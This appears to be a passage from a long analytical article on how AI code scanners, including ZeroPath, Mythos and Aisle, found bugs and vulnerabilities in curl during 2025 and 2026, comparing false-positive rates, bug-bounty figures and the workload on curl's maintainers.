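Rogers wrote that Stenberg had put the proportion of false positives at around 20%. For a list of 200 findings that led to 50 fixes, that would mean about 40 false positives and 110 findings that were neither false positives nor fixes. This calculation is rough, because the 20% may not apply exactly to the first list, some of the 110 were probably duplicates, and one fix could deal with several findings. Still, the scanner was evidently right much more often than the number of fixes suggests. Stenberg added that even the findings his team dismissed often contained some insight.

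The proportion of findings fixed seems to have stayed about the same in later scans. The 150 to 170 fixes from 600 findings amount to 25–28%, although the developers had not finished when Rogers and ZeroPath made their counts.

Rogers was more cautious about AI code scanners in general. He told Bressers that the better ones produced perhaps 10–20% false positives and others 50%, depending on the code. He guessed that copying their findings straight into bug reports would have worked about half the time.

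### Why the bounty figures are not comparable

About 5% of the reports that curl received through its bug bounty in the first half of 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities, while a quarter of Rogers's findings led to fixes. The two rates use different standards, so they don't show that his findings were five times as reliable. A bounty report counted as genuine only if the security team agreed that an attacker could exploit the problem, and even Rogers's Kerberos report would not have met that standard. The figure for his findings includes any that led to a fix, even a corrected comment.

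The 20% of ZeroPath's findings that were false positives is also not comparable to the 20% of bounty reports that were AI slop, because most of the remaining bounty reports were not vulnerabilities either, and Stenberg did not say how many of those described ordinary bugs.

The bugs from Rogers's lists were mostly minor. He described them to Bressers as logical flaws or off-by-one errors, mostly in old code and with at most a slight effect on security. When Stenberg described the lists in October 2025, he did not name any confirmed vulnerabilities. By May 2026, Stenberg thought that AI tools had led to "probably a dozen or more" CVEs in curl, but he did not say how many came from each tool. Curl's advisories credit Rogers with several CVEs from 2026, which he reported after joining Aisle.

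### Who did the checking?

Rogers filtered only his early reports, although the usual account is that a competent human filtered the output of an AI tool. Bressers began his interview assuming that Rogers could not have sent Stenberg a raw list.

According to ZeroPath, Rogers opened 20 pull requests and curl's developers produced 130 patches from the raw output. If those figures are right, the developers triaged the findings behind about 87% of the fixes, so the competent people assessing most of the bugs were Stenberg and Eissing.

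Rogers still played an important part. He had chosen the tool and written its instruction, and his first reports had led Stenberg to trust him enough to want the rest.

ZeroPath and Rogers, its customer, also differ over how the whole Kerberos feature was found to be broken. ZeroPath credits its scanner, but Rogers told Bressers that "we realized" this while he and curl's developers were working through the bug report. Both accounts may be partly right, because the scanner did detect the endless loop that had broken the feature.

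Checking the list took less time per item than checking bounty reports. Stenberg and Eissing went through more than 200 findings in a couple of days. If they worked ten hours a day, each finding took about 12 minutes of their combined time, compared with at least an hour and a half of the team's time for a single bounty report. A developer can quickly decide that a minor bug isn't worth fixing, but has to make sure that no attacker could use a supposed vulnerability before rejecting it.

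The developers had thought Rogers's first list was the only one, but he sent a second immediately after it. By 10 October, he and Fort had reported over 400 suspected problems, about 20 of them from Fort. Stenberg called this "a minor tsunami", though a welcome one.

Bressers doubted that someone who spends an hour a week on a project could cope with 60 reports. Rogers had already seen this problem at Squid, where the maintainers thanked him for his earlier, manual findings but had neither the time nor the money to fix them. Although he offered patches, it still took two and a half years to get through the list.

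### Commercial interests

Rogers said nobody had paid him for his first review of the products, but that he was open to payment. He also thought vendors should give open-source projects free access, which would be good advertising for the vendors. Bressers told him he was probably already doing more for the products than the vendors' own marketing.

ZeroPath was using the case in its marketing within weeks. In the title of an article on 21 October, it claimed that its scanner had "won over" curl. It quoted Stenberg's praise and ended by inviting readers to book a demonstration. The company had an obvious reason to choose the highest count and the most impressive bugs. But curl's developers decided which findings deserved a fix, and their fixes are public, so the central claim that the scanner found well over 100 real bugs does not depend on the company's word.

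Rogers later joined Aisle, a competitor of ZeroPath. In October 2025 he had not yet tried Aisle's product, though he noted that the company employed "some impressive names". By May 2026 he was reporting vulnerabilities to curl as a member of Aisle's research team. Aisle also credits him with investigating a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that its scanner had found. The move does not cast doubt on his 2025 review, which ranked ZeroPath first, but his later reports to curl also served as publicity for his employer. According to Aisle, the technology company Cohere bought it in November 2026.

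### The end of the bug bounty

Curl closed its bug bounty on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg described as an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". The bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, so it had attracted capable researchers as well as slop. The project also moved its vulnerability reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake. Curl returned to HackerOne in late February, without the rewards.

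Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that bad reports had been "practically gone" since spring 2026. He no longer called AI-written reports "slop", because they were now typically accurate, though far too long. They often included working proofs of concept, which used to take a reporter a lot of effort and now took "a prompt or two". Curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and AI had played some part in every one.

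From about March, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and the quality of the reports improved at the same time. Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people from sending nonsense, but it can't explain both changes. Better AI models are a more likely explanation, since they made it easier to find real problems and to demonstrate them.

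The security team confirmed about 15–16% of these reports as vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg. That was three times the rate of early 2025 and close to the one in six he remembered from before the AI slop. At one report a day, it would yield about 57 vulnerabilities a year, which fits Stenberg's late-spring projection of at least 60 CVEs for 2026.

About five out of six reports still did not describe a vulnerability, though few were made up. Stenberg observed that AI tools, like human reporters, were still bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs and at judging severity. Rogers's lists had largely avoided this problem because they did not present every finding as a vulnerability.

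The better reports were harder on the developers than the slop had been. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. For each one he had to verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug had entered the code, and draft an advisory. He was now working more than his usual 50 hours a week on curl, and for the first time his wife told him she was worried about his hours. He worried about his colleagues.

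On 24 June curl released version 8.21.0 with fixes for 18 CVEs, a record for the project. It then stopped accepting and processing vulnerability reports for all of July. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, sympathised with the decision, arguing that AI had made reports easier to produce without making them equally easy for maintainers to verify and fix.

### The Mythos scan

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at finding security flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl, but after weeks of delay, someone who already had access scanned its code for him. He received the results on 6 May.

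The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. As in the rest of that year's reports, the tool was good at finding errors but much worse at identifying which ones an attacker could exploit.

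Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. However, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that many in the industry saw the result as a sign of curl's robust security. The two views overlap, since Stenberg also pointed out that the first AI tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that each new bug was harder to find once those were fixed. Mythos examined code that had already received 200 to 300 fixes prompted by other AI tools, so comparing its 20 or so bugs with ZeroPath's 150 doesn't show which tool was better. A fair comparison would require running Mythos on the version of curl that Rogers scanned.

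### What the 2025 scans had left behind

Fixing the bugs that one scanner found still left others in curl. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg posted that only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, and that Mythos, ZeroPath and Codex Security could find nothing more. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), Aisle then scanned the code and sent curl 29 reports by the next day. Within days curl had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Of the remaining reports, Aisle says only one was a false positive and the others were minor bugs.

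Aisle presents this as a victory over the large AI laboratories. The numbers are fairly reliable, since Stenberg had published the other tools' results before Aisle started and curl's team decided which reports were valid. The cause of the difference is less clear, because Aisle does not say how much computing power or human work the scan took, and Stenberg's praise for the company mentions its "team of skilled humans" as well as its findings.

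Curl then asked Aisle for a full audit. Its next release, 8.23.0, came out a few weeks early, on 14 October, because one report had revealed what Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called "a rather significant flaw". He announced 22 vulnerabilities in advance. Aisle puts the final number at 24 and says 18 came from its audit. By its count, the audit brought its twelve-month total to 35 CVEs and 160 other bugs.

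Rogers reported many of these vulnerabilities himself. Aisle (2026) says he submitted all six of its CVEs in the June release. One of them had been in the code since March 2001, making it the oldest vulnerability yet reported in curl. If an application changed the certificate it used to identify itself, curl could keep using a connection opened with the old one. Rogers reported the flaw on 13 May and also wrote the patch, according to curl's *CVE 2026 8932* (2026).

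In October, curl credited Rogers with finding at least six more bugs, all of low severity. One was in the TFTP code, where ZeroPath had found a year earlier that a port check was missing. Rogers's bug meant that a malicious server could answer a download request as if it were an upload request. Curl might then send the server data left over from an earlier, unrelated transfer.

All of these flaws were already in curl when Rogers scanned it in September 2025, and some had been there for well over a decade. Either ZeroPath missed them, or its descriptions did not convince the developers that the flaws mattered. So the 2025 findings, though mostly accurate, were far from complete, even in parts of the code where the scanner had done well.
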